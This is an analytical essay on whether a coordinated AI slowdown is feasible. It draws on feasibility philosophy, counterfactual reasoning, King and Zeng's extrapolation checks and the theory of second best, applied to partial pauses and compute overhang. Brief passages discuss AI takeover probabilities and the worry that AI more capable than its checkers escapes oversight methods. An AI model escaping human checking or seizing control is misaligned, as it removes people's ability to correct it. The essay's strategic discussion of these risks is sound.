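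The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Nicholas Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible for an agent or group of agents if they would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. Leaving aside outcomes that come about by accident, the chance of an outcome is the chance that the agents try multiplied by the chance that they succeed if they do. Suppose an AI company has a 2 percent chance of trying to pause for six months, and a 95 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The pause is very feasible, even though it has only a 1.9 percent chance of happening.

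The distinction matters for criticism as well as for planning. *Feasibility in Action and Attitude* (Brennan and Southwood, 2007) discusses the principle that people ought to do something only if it is feasible for them. If feasibility doesn't depend on whether people will try, a company can't escape criticism by pointing to its own reluctance. A heavy burden doesn't make something infeasible either. Some philosophers have defined feasibility as what people can achieve without undue burden, but Southwood objects that a burdensome option may still deserve consideration when the alternatives are worse.

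Some people could succeed if they tried but can't bring themselves to try. In Southwood's example, the swimmer Michael Phelps has a pathological phobia of jellyfish, and someone is drowning nearby in water that contains harmless jellyfish. Phelps would easily save the person if he tried, but there is no prospect of his trying. Under the 2007 definition the rescue is feasible, which many people find hard to accept, although some philosophers do accept it. David Wiens's account avoids this result by limiting what is feasible to what is possible with the resources we now have, including people's capacity to be motivated.

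An AI executive who refuses to pause is mostly unlike Phelps. Hassabis says he would pause if everyone else did, and a reluctance that would disappear if circumstances changed is not an incapacity. But an organisation can face a constraint that works much like a phobia. If a company's board would replace any chief executive who stopped training, then nobody who tries to pause can keep the job for long. In that case it is true, but not very useful, to say that the company would succeed if it tried.

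Southwood's later paper, *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness*, gives feasibility a different role. It argues that we use claims about feasibility to settle which options are fit to deliberate about at all, not to choose between them. An option drops out if something insurmountable stops the agent from carrying it out, from deciding on it, or from settling the outcome by deciding. On this view, deliberation is also usually about one's own conduct, which helps to explain a common disagreement about whether a slowdown is realistic. A president who said "I can't sign a treaty, because I won't" would be talking nonsense. For a safety researcher, though, the president's unwillingness is a fact about the world. The researcher can't deliberate about whether to sign, only about whether to draft a treaty or spend the year on something else.

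All of these accounts have trouble with groups. "The world" is not an agent, and it is unclear what it would mean for it to try. If we suppose instead that everyone concerned tries together, we assume the joint effort whose absence was the problem. Every user of Craigslist would succeed in moving if they all tried on the same Monday, so the test counts that move as feasible, and it would count adequate institutions as feasible for the same reason. Southwood notes that even when each member of a group can do their part, it is a further question whether they can work together in the way that success requires. Stemplowska, in *Feasibility*, argues that some collective requirements that seem feasible are not, and proposes a more constrained version of the test. For AI, at least, a claim about feasibility is not very informative until someone specifies who is supposed to be trying.

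### How far away it feels

Remoteness can also be psychological. According to construal level theory, as set out in *Temporal Construal* (Trope and Liberman, 2003), people picture distant events abstractly, in terms of their purpose, and near ones concretely, in terms of how to carry them out. The theory covers distance in time and space, social distance, and the distance between real and hypothetical events. Because a goal's value is part of the abstract picture and its difficulty is part of the concrete one, the theory predicts that people judge distant plans more by how desirable they are and near plans more by how practical they are.

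In one experiment that Trope and Liberman describe, students at Tel Aviv University chose between course assignments that were interesting or dull, with readings in Hebrew (easy for them) or English (harder). They put ease ahead of interest when the assignment started immediately, but did the reverse when it started nine weeks later, although they would have one week for the work in both cases. In another experiment, people planned 81.5 hours of activities for a week a year away, compared with 67.5 hours for the coming week.

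The evidence for this theory has become much weaker, which is a reason for caution in applying it to AI. The theory would predict that someone who imagines a world authority would think about how good it would be and overlook practical questions, such as who would pay its inspectors.

In one of its founding experiments, from 1998, 32 participants imagined doing 19 everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and chose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or, more abstractly, "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose more of the abstract descriptions, by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) reports a replication with 2,941 people, part of a project with 78 laboratories and 11,775 participants. On average,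 people chose 9.41 abstract descriptions for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow, a difference of 0.08 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of the original effect.

The project also tested unlikelihood, the kind of distance that matters most for imagined worlds. Participants imagined helping a friend who would move house only if a job application succeeded. Those who read that the chance of this was 95 percent chose an average of 4.53 abstract descriptions out of nine, and those who read that it was 5 percent chose 4.62, a difference that could easily be random. Distance in space had no clear effect either. Social distance seemed to make people choose fewer abstract descriptions, but this effect disappeared once Calderon and colleagues allowed for the abstract descriptions being more flattering.

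In defense of the theory, the commentary *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* objects that participants were inattentive, translations were bad and instructions were weak or confusing. It also reports a reanalysis and a new study that do find an effect of time. Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the estimate was still 0.08 when Calderon and colleagues left out the 21.5 percent of people in the time experiment who failed a comprehension check. A separate project, *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), repeated 20 studies sampled from the published literature, with two and a half times as many participants, and 19 failed to replicate.

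The 78 laboratories tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not whether it makes them care more about desirability than practicality, which is the part that would matter for planning. That second claim may still be true, but it would be rash to use it to explain anyone's picture of a coordinated world. A simpler explanation for why such pictures are vague is that nobody has yet had to put them into practice.

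### Three cases on four measures

Suppose one of three things happens in early 2027: a leading American developer stops training new frontier models for six months, Congress passes a law requiring a licence for large training runs, or the United States and China agree to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centres. The ratings below are rough judgements, and others could reasonably disagree with some of them.

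| Case | Similarity to the present | Path | Feasibility | Felt distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer pauses | Very close: one company changes its plans | One decision, if the board agrees | Very high if the company tries | Near: familiar people and next quarter's work |
| National licensing law | Fairly close: a new agency, but the same companies and foreign rivals | Several decisions, by Congress, the president, an agency and probably the courts | High if the president and congressional leaders try, low if one senator does | Middling: a familiar kind of law |
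| Verified US-China slowdown | Far: foreign inspectors and joint limits on an industry | Few decisions to begin, many to finish | About even at best if both governments try | Far for most people, nearer for those who have worked on a detailed plan |

The slowdown looks like the most remote case, but not on every measure. By Lewis's ranking it may be fairly close, if a small change of mind in each capital would be enough to start it. It may also be easier to start than a licensing law, which needs majorities in both houses. Two leaders could announce a slowdown after a phone call, at least if the American president could rely on existing powers. Carrying it out would take much longer, because chipmakers, other countries and designers of inspection equipment would all have to do their share.

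The feasibility rating for the slowdown is based on the 48 percent chance that the deal in *AI 2040* fails within ten years. The rating is an upper limit, because the two governments might also fail to agree on terms.

A feasibility rating depends on how the goal is described, and descriptions that make an action look easy tend to leave out its purpose. The developer's pause is rated highly feasible because its goal is described as stopping one company's training runs, which is nearly certain to succeed. But if the company pauses to give the world more time before superintelligence, it may fail, because its rivals carry on and may soon catch up.

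These ratings don't include the chance that anyone will try, which can be higher for a harder arrangement. A pause by one developer is the easiest of the three to carry out, but that developer would bear nearly all of the burden. Hassabis would join a universal pause, which is harder to bring about, but not a partial one.

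## How far can claims about a remote world be trusted?

If one American developer paused for six months, we could predict much of what would follow, because nearly everything else would carry on as before. A verified slowdown by the United States and China is harder to predict, because it would put inspectors, allies and voters in circumstances none of them has faced. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus holds that we know best the social arrangements near our own, and something similar seems to be true of counterfactuals. As the imagined world becomes less like ours, fewer present facts hold in it, and the cases we have observed become a poorer guide.

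### Which facts may stay?

The "if" part of a conditional implies very little until we add some facts to it. "If that match had been struck, it would have lit" is true only if the match was dry and there was oxygen around it. But in 1947 the philosopher Nelson Goodman pointed out that we can't add every fact. For example, the match did not actually light. If we keep that fact and the oxygen, we get the absurd result that if the match had been struck, it would have been damp.

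Goodman calls the facts we may keep "cotenable" with the antecedent, meaning that they could still have held had the antecedent been true. As he saw, this explains one counterfactual by means of another, so it is not a mechanical test. We can still use it to identify what to argue about, which is whether a given fact could still have held. Lewis later tried to decide what stays fixed by ranking similarities.

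*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) applies the idea to a dispute about the First World War. Stephen Van Evera blamed the war largely on a "cult of the offensive", a habit among European soldiers and politicians of glorifying attack. He argued that if leaders had recognised how strong the defence was, they would have been less tempted to mobilise first, and the quarrel between Austria and Serbia would probably have stayed small. Scott Sagan replied that the great powers had offensive plans partly to protect their allies. With purely defensive plans, Germany might have been unable to make a credible threat on Austria's behalf, and smaller wars might have followed. Sagan thought that changing the leaders' belief about defence would also have changed much of what Van Evera held fixed.

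The same dispute can arise about AI. If Washington and Beijing trusted each other enough to slow down together, the United States would probably stop restricting the sale of advanced chips to China, assuming the restrictions exist because of the rivalry. Chinese developers would then have more chips than they do now. Investors might put less money into AI companies because they could no longer hope to back a winner who takes everything, or they might put in more because a stable agreement is good for business. Anyone who says what a coordinated world would do has already made assumptions about such effects, usually without noticing.

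Fearon expects cotenability to be easier to satisfy for small causes, such as a particular policy decision, than for big ones, such as nationalism. Historical records often show leaders weighing several options, so we can imagine them choosing another one without changing much else. A board's decision to approve a training run is a similarly small cause. Adequate institutions are at least as big a cause as nationalism, and they would have changed a great many decisions before the first one about AI.

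### Elster's dilemma

Jon Elster raised a related difficulty in *Logic and Society* (1978). The economic historian Robert Fogel had tried to measure how much railroads contributed to American growth by imagining the nineteenth century without them. To work out whether somebody would then have invented the internal combustion engine sooner, we would need a theory of technical change. But a theory good enough to tell us that would probably also imply that people were bound to invent railroads when they did, which would make the world Fogel imagined impossible.

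Describing in detail how a coordinated world would manage AI requires a theory of when states cooperate. A good theory would also explain why the United States and China have cooperated so little, and it might even imply that, given their history, they could not have done otherwise.

Fearon answers that whether an event had to happen has no direct bearing on what it caused. An inevitable storm can still have sunk the ship. A critic who wants to reject a counterfactual has to show that changing the cause would also have changed something else that mattered to the outcome, which is again the question of cotenability. This seems right for explanations and criticism, since rivalry may have sped up AI development even if the rivalry was inevitable. It is less help to a planner, who wants to make the antecedent true and so has to take seriously a good argument that nobody could.

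Elster's own remedy was to look for a point in the past from which history could have branched and reached the imagined situation by a permitted route. Corfield, in *counterfactual*, quotes Weinryb's view that Fogel, who was interested in an America without railroads in 1890, should therefore have traced a possible history from about 1830, when railroads arrived. Weinryb calls this "a huge task". Tracing a history that leads to adequate institutions would be even harder, because nobody knows in which decade the branch would have to start.

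### Two models that fit equally well

Political scientists often answer "what if" questions with statistical models, where the loss of confidence can be quantified. King and Zeng, in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (2006), describe a model that predicts an American president's approval from the inflation rate. It may give a fairly reliable answer for a rise in inflation of 2 percentage points. The same formula will also produce an answer for a rise of 200 points, with a wider margin of error. But that margin is calculated on the assumption that the formula is correct, and we have no observations anywhere near 200 points to check the formula against.

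King and Zeng prove that the room for disagreement between models grows with distance. Take two models, g₁ and g₂, that predict about the same outcome at X*, a point in the middle of the data. Suppose that the slope of the first is never steeper than L₁ and the slope of the second never steeper than L₂. At a more distant point x, the first model's prediction can have moved by at most L₁ times the distance from X*, and the second's by at most L₂ times that distance. The worst case is that they have moved in opposite directions, so that, approximately,

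|g₁(x) − g₂(x)| ≤ (L₁ + L₂) × |x − X*|

If the steepest slopes are 2 and 3, the models can disagree by up to 5 at a distance of one unit and by up to 50 at a distance of ten. These are upper limits, and two models may agree even at large distances. But if they disagree there, we can't use the data to choose between them, and searching for a better model doesn't help.

King and Zeng offer two checks for whether a question reaches too far beyond the data, neither of which requires choosing a model. The first uses the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the observed cases. For one variable, the hull is the span from the lowest value to the highest. For two, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points on a graph. With more variables, a case is inside the hull if it is a weighted average of observed cases, where no weight is negative and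 the weights add up to one. A computer can search for such weights in seconds without working out the shape of the hull, a step that had made the test impractical for more than a few variables. Questions about cases inside the hull require interpolation, and those about cases outside it require extrapolation, which is generally riskier.

A point can be inside the hull and still be far from any observed case, if the cases all lie around the edge. The second check therefore measures distance directly, with a formula adapted from the statistician J. C. Gower:

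G² = (1/K) × Σ |xₖ − yₖ| / rₖ

Here x is the imagined case, y is an observed one, K is the number of features, and rₖ is the range of feature k in the data. We divide the difference between the two cases on each feature by that feature's range, then average the results. A result of 0 means the cases are identical, and 0.3 means they differ by an average of 30 percent of each feature's range. If the result is above 1 for any observed case, the imagined case must be outside the hull.

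Suppose we have data on past agreements to restrain a technology (the numbers are invented). We want to know whether one of these agreements can help us judge two proposals for AI.

| Feature | Range in the data | Past agreement | Joint testing of AI models | Verified AI slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that must comply | 2 to 42 | 12 | 10 | 32 |
| Share of activity that inspectors can see | 20% to 100% | 60% | 52% | 100% |
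| Business given up each year | $0 to $10 billion | $4 billion | $5.5 billion | $200 billion |

For joint testing, the differences are 2/40, 8/80 and 1.5/10, or 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, which average 0.10. For the slowdown, they are 20/40, 40/80 and 196/10, or 0.5, 0.5 and 19.6, which average about 6.9. As a rule of thumb, King and Zeng count an observed case as near if it is no further away than roughly the average distance between pairs of cases in the data, which was about 0.1 in their data on democracy. By that standard, the past agreement has some bearing on joint testing and almost none on the slowdown.

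Nearly all of the slowdown's distance comes from the money. Without that row, its distance would be 0.5, which is still far but no longer out of range. The checks take the list of features as given, so they can't show whether it includes the right ones. That is a serious limitation for AI, where people disagree about which features of past agreements matter.

### Autocratic Canada

King and Zeng tried the checks on data that the State Failure Task Force had collected to predict the collapse of states. The data cover each country's form of government, openness to trade, infant mortality and several other features. The data offer little evidence about what would have happened if Canada had become an autocracy in 1996 with its other features unchanged, because no autocracy in them was enough like Canada. That case falls outside the hull, as does Saudi Arabia becoming a full democracy in the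 same year. Poland returning to autocracy in 1990 and Hungary becoming a full democracy in 1989 both fall inside it. About a quarter of the data lay within a distance of 0.1 of the imagined Hungary, but essentially none lay that close to the imagined Saudi Arabia.

These examples are easy to judge without a formula. But many researchers implicitly ask the harder questions when they estimate the effect of democracy across all countries at once. King and Zeng imagined switching every full democracy to autocracy and every autocracy to full democracy, which gave 5,814 cases, each one country in one year. Only 28.4 percent were inside the hull, including 53.1 percent of the democracies turned into autocracies and 17.6 percent of the autocracies turned into full democracies. When they turned the autocracies into partial democracies instead, the share for autocracies rose to 61.8 percent, though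 on average only 4.2 percent of the data were near the imagined case. So we know more about partial reforms than about full ones, but not much about either.

A question can also move beyond the range of the available data as the facts change. King and Zeng (2007), in *When Can History Be Our Guide?*, found that the question of what would happen if Haiti went from a partial to a full democracy was inside the convex hull of the data in the early to mid-1990s. By 1996 conditions there had worsened, and the same question was well outside the hull.

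The 2007 paper also identifies a problem with an influential result. Michael Doyle and Nicholas Sambanis had studied 124 civil wars, seven of which involved large United Nations operations that combined peacekeeping with civilian work such as running elections. In their model, such an operation multiplied the odds of a successful peace by 23. King and Zeng asked what would have happened in each war if the UN had done the opposite of what it did, and found that none of these imagined cases was inside the hull.

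King and Zeng then made a single change to the model, letting the effect of a UN operation depend on how long the war had lasted. The old and new models gave nearly identical predictions for all but six of the wars as they actually happened. For the imagined cases, the two models' predictions were almost unrelated. Where the old model gave a 50 percent chance of success, the new one might give almost any chance from 0 to 100 percent. They conclude only that these data could not settle whether UN operations work.

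Sambanis and Alexander Michaelides later objected that the checks are too strict. King and Zeng (2009), in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, grant that they may be, for a researcher who already knows the right formula and knows that it still applies in the imagined case. Astronomers are in this position when they calculate an eclipse centuries ahead, but social scientists almost never are. King and Zeng end with Mark Twain's joke about the lower Mississippi, which had been getting shorter by 1.3 miles a year. Twain projected this rate backwards and concluded that the river must have been more than 1.3 million miles long a million years earlier.

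Forecasts of how a coordinated world would behave are much more like Twain's extrapolation of the Mississippi's length than like the prediction of an eclipse. States have restrained some technologies, but never one with the commercial value and possible dangers of advanced AI, and no tested law connects those cases with AI.

### What experts find plausible

When people lack data, they rely on their theories and imagination. Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, studied how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly went another way. Experts who were strongly committed to general laws of politics and disliked leaving questions open were more likely to reject such claims when their theory already explained the actual outcome. For example, someone who believes that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace has a motive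 to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

Tetlock and Lebow also ran experiments, in which imagination had the opposite effect. Experts judged how likely it had been that the missile crisis would end more violently than it did. Some judged the violent endings as a single group, while others judged more specific kinds separately, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread beyond it. The total probability was higher when experts judged the kinds separately. That is incoherent, because dividing a set of outcomes into parts can't make the set more likely. For example, using invented figures, a person might give "some kind of war" a 10 percent chance, then give each of four kinds of war 4 percent and not notice that these add up to 16.

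It is hard to say which answer was more accurate. Thinking through the specific endings may have reminded the experts of dangers they had overlooked, or it may only have made the endings more vivid.

Both habits are likely to affect arguments about AI. A strategist who believes that great powers always race will tend to dismiss every story in which they don't, and may treat the present race as confirmation. Someone who has spent a year working out how inspectors would find smuggled chips may come to think a treaty is more likely than it is. But working out details doesn't always have this effect. *AI 2040* sets out its plan at length and still describes it as unlikely to happen.

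### Six conditions at 80 percent

Adding detail to a story should make us less confident in it, since every detail is another way for it to be wrong. Suppose a slowdown works only if six things happen: the inspectors find the chips, both governments keep their word, their successors do too, no third country builds a rival project, researchers use the extra time well, and regulators recognise when it is safe to continue. If each has an 80 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that all six happen is only about 26 percent.

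This calculation, which sceptics of long arguments about AI often favour, assumes that the conditions are independent, but conditions like these, like political decisions, seldom are. Suppose there is an even chance of a frightening AI accident that both governments take seriously. If it happens, each condition has a 98 percent chance of being met, and if it doesn't, each has a 62 percent chance. Each condition still has an 80 percent chance overall, but the chance of meeting all six is half of 0.98⁶ plus half of 0.62⁶, or about 47 percent. The accident is a common cause, so the conditions tend to be met or missed together.

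If six conditions each have an 80 percent chance of being met and always succeed or fail together, the chance of meeting all six is also 80 percent. If they are independent, it is about 26 percent. It can be lower still, even zero, if meeting some conditions gets in the way of others. For example, an accident that frightened both governments into negotiating might also lead each to blame the other or hide its own research. Anyone who multiplies the six probabilities, or refuses to, should therefore explain how the conditions affect one another.

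Common causes also mean that the counterfactual that changes least may not be the safest. In the 2006 paper, King and Zeng discuss countries that become democratic. Democracy may raise incomes, so asking about democracy with income held fixed can mean asking about something that doesn't happen in practice. Asking about democracy and income rising together changes more about the country but may stay closer to the data. Similarly, a world where an accident changes public opinion, national laws and relations with China all at once may be easier to reason about than one where only relations with China change, because we have at least seen disasters change several things together.

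### Would a coordinated world go slower?

Coordination alone doesn't imply caution, although people who work on AI strategy often claim that a coordinated world would develop AI more slowly. If governments could agree on anything but thought AI no more dangerous than the telephone, they would share their chips and data, drop their export controls and stop duplicating one another's work, and they might well go faster. Similarly, Britain and the United States pooled their scientists during the Second World War to get an atomic bomb sooner.

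The claim therefore needs a second assumption, that the people in charge recognise a serious danger and want time to deal with it. Adequate institutions would recognise a real danger, so the claim also depends on whether the danger is real. But if "well coordinated" just means "would do the sensible thing", and the speaker already thinks that slowing down is sensible, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about AI from it.

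The claim that a coordinated world concerned about AI would develop it more slowly than ours needs only a short argument. Competition is one of the main reasons developers give for their speed, and coordination would remove much of it. Hassabis and Amodei also both said at Davos that they would favour a slower pace under the right conditions. This is fairly weak evidence, because they risk little by saying so while nobody can offer them those conditions. Ending the rivalry would also change other things, such as export controls, and some of those changes might speed up some developers. Still, a government that wanted to go slower and could control every large project would have to be very incompetent to end up going faster.

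This supports only a claim about direction. The claim that a coordinated world would take six more years is much less secure, because it depends on what the researchers would find, how patient the public would be and how fast chips would improve.

### Would it solve alignment?

Another common claim is that a coordinated world would solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Coordination could provide more time, money and openness for this work, but it would not change how hard the problem is. In Goodman's terms, the difficulty of alignment is a fact we may clearly keep when we imagine a coordinated world, but we don't know how difficult it is.

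Two views of alignment both fit much of our experience so far. The first is that alignment is like ordinary engineering: people find and fix faults in weaker systems, and the lessons carry over to stronger ones, so ten more years of work would make a great difference. The second is that today's methods work because people can still check what an AI has done, and that these methods will stop working once the AI is more capable than the people checking it. Ten more years of improving them might then achieve little, unless somebody found a different approach. Like King and Zeng's two models, these views can lead to the same conclusions about systems already tested and very different ones about superintelligence, so more years of testing weaker systems may not show which view is right.

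The claim that a coordinated world would go slower is easier to trust than the claim about alignment. It concerns what people would choose without the pressure of competition, and we have long experience of how people act with and without competitors. The claim about alignment depends on much of the same political argument, but also on the answer to a technical question that political argument can't settle.

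It is easier to defend the weaker claim that a coordinated world would have a better chance of solving alignment. Lifland's estimates for *AI 2040* fit this claim, with a takeover much less likely under a verified slowdown than in a race, though still far from negligible. The claim could still be wrong, for instance if chips and banned algorithms accumulated during a slowdown that later collapsed. But advocates of a treaty only need to show that it would improve the odds enough to outweigh its drawbacks, even if coordination might not solve the problem.

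## Is a partial version of a good arrangement better than none?

The case for an AI treaty usually assumes that all the major developers obey it. The treaty governments eventually sign will probably be weaker than the drafts. It might leave out a country, employ too few inspectors, or last two years instead of the ten its drafters wanted. A weaker treaty would sometimes still bring some of the benefit, but it could also leave the world worse off than no treaty.

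### Two developers

In an invented example, a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to be first to build a very powerful AI. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 percent if the careful company is first and 20 percent if the careless one is, so the total risk is 12.5 percent. Slowing down would give each company more time for safety work, which would cut these risks to 3 and 10 percent. If both slow down together, neither gains on the other, and the total risk falls to 6.5 percent.

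Suppose instead that only the careful company slows down, and its chance of leading drops to 10 percent. Its AI would be safer, but the careless company would probably lead. The total risk is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 20, or 18.3 percent.

| Who slows down | Chance that the careful company leads | Risk if it leads | Risk if the careless company leads | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 5% | 20% | 12.5% |
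| Both | 50% | 3% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Only the careful company | 10% | 3% | 20% | 18.3% |
| Only the careless company | 90% | 5% | 10% | 5.5% |

In the last row, the careless company slows down alone and is also assumed to have only a 10 percent chance of leading. The risk is then even lower than if both slow down, because the careful company is very likely to lead. An agreement that only one company keeps can therefore be worse than no agreement or better than one that both keep, depending on which company keeps it. Voluntary pauses risk the worse outcome, because the company that volunteers is likely to be the careful one.

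If the careful company slows down alone and keeps a chance p of leading, the total risk in percent is 3p + 20(1 − p), or 20 − 17p. That is below 12.5 only if p is above about 44 percent, so the company can lose only about 6 points of its original 50 percent chance before slowing down stops reducing the total risk. Even if slowing down made its AI perfectly safe, the company would still need to keep a 37.5 percent chance of leading.

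It would help much more if the careless company learned from the careful one. Suppose the careful company used its extra time to find safety methods that its rival then adopted, which cut the rival's risk from 20 to 12 percent. Even with a 10 percent chance that the careful company leads, the total risk would be 11.1 percent, lower than if neither had slowed down.

### The theory of second best

The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published a general result about such cases in 1956. In theory, an economy can reach a state where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, but only if it meets a long list of conditions. Lipsey and Lancaster proved that when one condition can't be met, it can be a mistake for a government to meet as many of the others as possible. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, by the political theorist Wiens (2019), quotes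 their conclusion that the other conditions, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable".

*Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee* (Lipsey, 2007) summarises one of their examples, in which a small country makes one good, say beer, and imports two others, say wine and cheese. With no other distortions, the best tariff on each import would be zero. But suppose the country cannot remove its tariff on wine, which leads people to drink too little wine and too much beer. Should it at least abolish the tariff on cheese?

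If people eat cheese with wine, the country should subsidise cheese so that they drink more wine. If they eat cheese with beer, it should tax cheese even more heavily than wine, to discourage beer. If cheese is a substitute for both drinks, the best tariff on it is between zero and the tariff on wine. Free trade in cheese is therefore the right policy only if everything else is traded freely too.

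The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose we choose quantities x₁ to xₙ to make some measure of value, F, as large as possible, within a limit on resources, G = 0. Write Fᵢ for the value that a little more of xᵢ would add, and Gᵢ for the resources it would use up. At the best point, the last unit of resources adds the same value wherever we spend it, since otherwise we could gain by moving resources around. For each quantity i, compared with the last one, n, this means that

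Fᵢ / Fₙ = Gᵢ / Gₙ

These are the conditions for the ideal. Now suppose that something prevents us from meeting the first of them, so that F₁/Fₙ = k × G₁/Gₙ, where k is not 1. This acts as a second limit. When we choose xᵢ, we now also have to consider how it affects that limit, an effect we can call Hᵢ. If β and μ are the prices, in lost value, of the first and second limits, the best we can do satisfies Fᵢ = βGᵢ + μHᵢ. The conditions for the other quantities therefore become

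Fᵢ / Fₙ = (βGᵢ + μHᵢ) / (βGₙ + μHₙ)

This matches the old condition only if μ is zero, meaning the obstacle leaves us no worse off, or if Hᵢ/Gᵢ equals Hₙ/Gₙ. In general neither is true, so the quantities we are still free to choose should also depart from the ideal pattern. Later economists worked out the exceptions, which require, roughly, that the parts of the economy do not affect one another.

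In the example of the two companies, a partial arrangement goes wrong for the same reason as in this theorem, because how much good one company does by slowing down depends on whether the other does too. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to the example, since it concerns quantities that vary smoothly, while each company either slows down or doesn't.

### Beyond economics

As Lipsey and Lancaster noted in passing, the proof holds for any problem of making something as large as possible within limits, not just problems about trade or prices. Wiens uses this to extend the theorem to political ideals. Suppose the ideal society strikes a certain balance between freedom, equality and security. If we can't get the right balance between freedom and security, we should not necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and equality, even if we could reach it.

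Wiens's worked example doesn't quite show this. It measures a society's value by multiplying equality, freedom and security (e × f × s), subject to the limit f + e²s² = 1. The two balances that Wiens treats as separate conditions are then the same equation, f = 2e²s², so a society that misses one must also miss the other. However, the general argument doesn't depend on this example.

Wiens also points out that many obstacles don't cause this problem. If we have to give up more freedom to get the same equality and security, we should have less of them, as anyone would expect. If there is a limit on how much equality we can have, the right trade-off between freedom and security stays the same. The theorem's surprising conclusion applies when we can't get the right balance between two things. Something similar seems true of AI. A treaty whose members can afford only half the inspectors they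 wanted may work like a smaller version of the original, but a treaty that slows one developer and not another is much more likely to cause trouble, because it changes the balance between them.

Philosophers have sometimes taken the theorem to mean that we should never try to approximate an ideal. Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, object that the theorem shows only that the closest option isn't always the best. They compare two patients. The first needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, and should take either if the other is out of stock. The second needs one pill for a dangerous heart condition and another to control the first pill's debilitating side effects, so taking only one may be a bad idea.

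Getting close can also fail when the benefit comes only at a threshold. In another of Hammerton and Patra's examples, a government adds $1,000 to the retirement savings of anyone who puts in at least $1,000, so a person who puts in $900 gets nothing from the government. Searching for hidden AI chips may be like this. If a dangerous training run needs 1 percent of the world's chips (an invented figure), inspectors provide little protection by finding 90 percent of all chips but a great deal by finding 99.5 percent, which leaves too few for a run.

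Schwarz's *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best* suggests that the best option within reach may well be the one closest to the ideal after all, provided we measure closeness by things that are good in themselves and that each add to the total independently. This is plausible, but the number of companies that pause or countries that sign is not good in itself, and a treaty with thirty signatures can be further from the ideal in terms of risk than a treaty with two.

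### What if nobody knows which way it goes?

Someone who can't tell whether a partial measure will help might follow the ideal rule anyway. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued for this in 1977. Ng assumed that each further step away from the ideal rule does more harm than the last. A step in the wrong direction then does more harm than an equal step in the right direction does good, so if we have no idea which direction is right, we should keep to the ideal rule. In the example above, the country would abolish the tariff on cheese.

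Lipsey replies that the harm need not grow like this. For a kind of consumer preference that economists often assume, each increase in a tariff eventually does less harm than the last, and this reverses Ng's argument if the tariff the country can't remove is high enough. He adds, in the abstract of *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* (2012), that the effect of any one policy change depends on the specific context. He concludes that economists still have something to offer, but that they should study particular cases and pursue narrower goals than maximising everyone's welfare, such as cutting a pollutant by a given amount at the lowest cost.

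Ng's argument gives little help to a careful AI company, because the company rarely knows as little as the argument assumes. It knows roughly how far ahead it is and how its closest rival behaves, the two things that mattered most in the example. Wiens (2016), in *Assessing ideal theories*, similarly concludes that the theory of second best doesn't show that reformers are wrong to aim at a political ideal, but it does mean they need to work out what causes what and compare the alternatives.

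### Partial pauses and narrow coalitions

Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause. If so, a three-month pause by all the American developers would leave them with much of their lead, while a year-long pause would eliminate it. Whether that would be bad depends on whether the Chinese developers are more careless, which people often assume without much argument. If they are about as careful as the Americans, losing the lead would have little effect on the total risk, though the US government would have other reasons to mind.

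What a narrow coalition can achieve depends more on what its members control than on how many there are. If the members include the countries that design and make advanced chips, they can slow outsiders by refusing to sell to them, and so lose less ground by holding back themselves. A coalition of worried governments with no developers and no chip factories would give up little and change little. A group of careful developers with no hold over the careless ones is in the worst position, the one in the third row of the table. (Whether any one of them ought to hold back regardless is partly a moral question, and depends on more than the total risk.)

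A pause can also be partial in time, and the danger then is a sudden jump in the computing power developers use when it ends. Suppose that governments stop all large training runs for five years but let chipmakers carry on, and that the world's computing power for AI doubles every year (again an invented figure). When the pause ends, developers have 32 times as much computing power as when it began. They can use all of it at once, whereas without the pause they would have used the increase gradually, over several generations of models, and could have learned from the faults of each one. This is the main point of the "dry tinder" objection that Forethought raised against AI 2040's Plan A, and which thezvi credits to Tom Davidson.

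This is another form of the theory of second best. A world that could control AI completely would limit both training runs and whatever else could make a sudden jump in capabilities possible. A pause that limits only training runs may be worse than no pause if it collapses and allows such a jump.

The plan would limit the jump by destroying many of the stored chips if the deal breaks down. A treaty could also limit the number of new chips, but this would be expensive for everyone who wants to use existing AI. The five years also have some value in themselves, since researchers can spend them on safety. Whether that makes up for the jump depends on whether researchers would learn more from five years of studying existing models or from watching several new generations appear. If the hardest problems show up only in more capable models, a pause followed by a jump looks bad. If researchers already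 know what to work on and only need more time, it looks much better. The estimates in *AI 2040* favour the pause, even if the deal later fails.

Stored computing power is hardly a problem when a single company pauses, because its rivals would buy the chips and use them. The danger of a sudden jump is greatest when nearly all developers pause, whereas the danger of losing the lead is greatest when few do. So a country that joins a pause reduces the danger of losing the lead but may increase the danger of a sudden jump.

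### A poor version of a big plan, or a good version of a small one?

Greenblatt thinks even a worse version of AI 2040's Plan A would help, calling the plan "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" in a comment that thezvi quotes. Greenblatt also thinks that badly executed versions could develop into better ones, and that the plan's core, verification and very strong transparency, would help a lot by itself.

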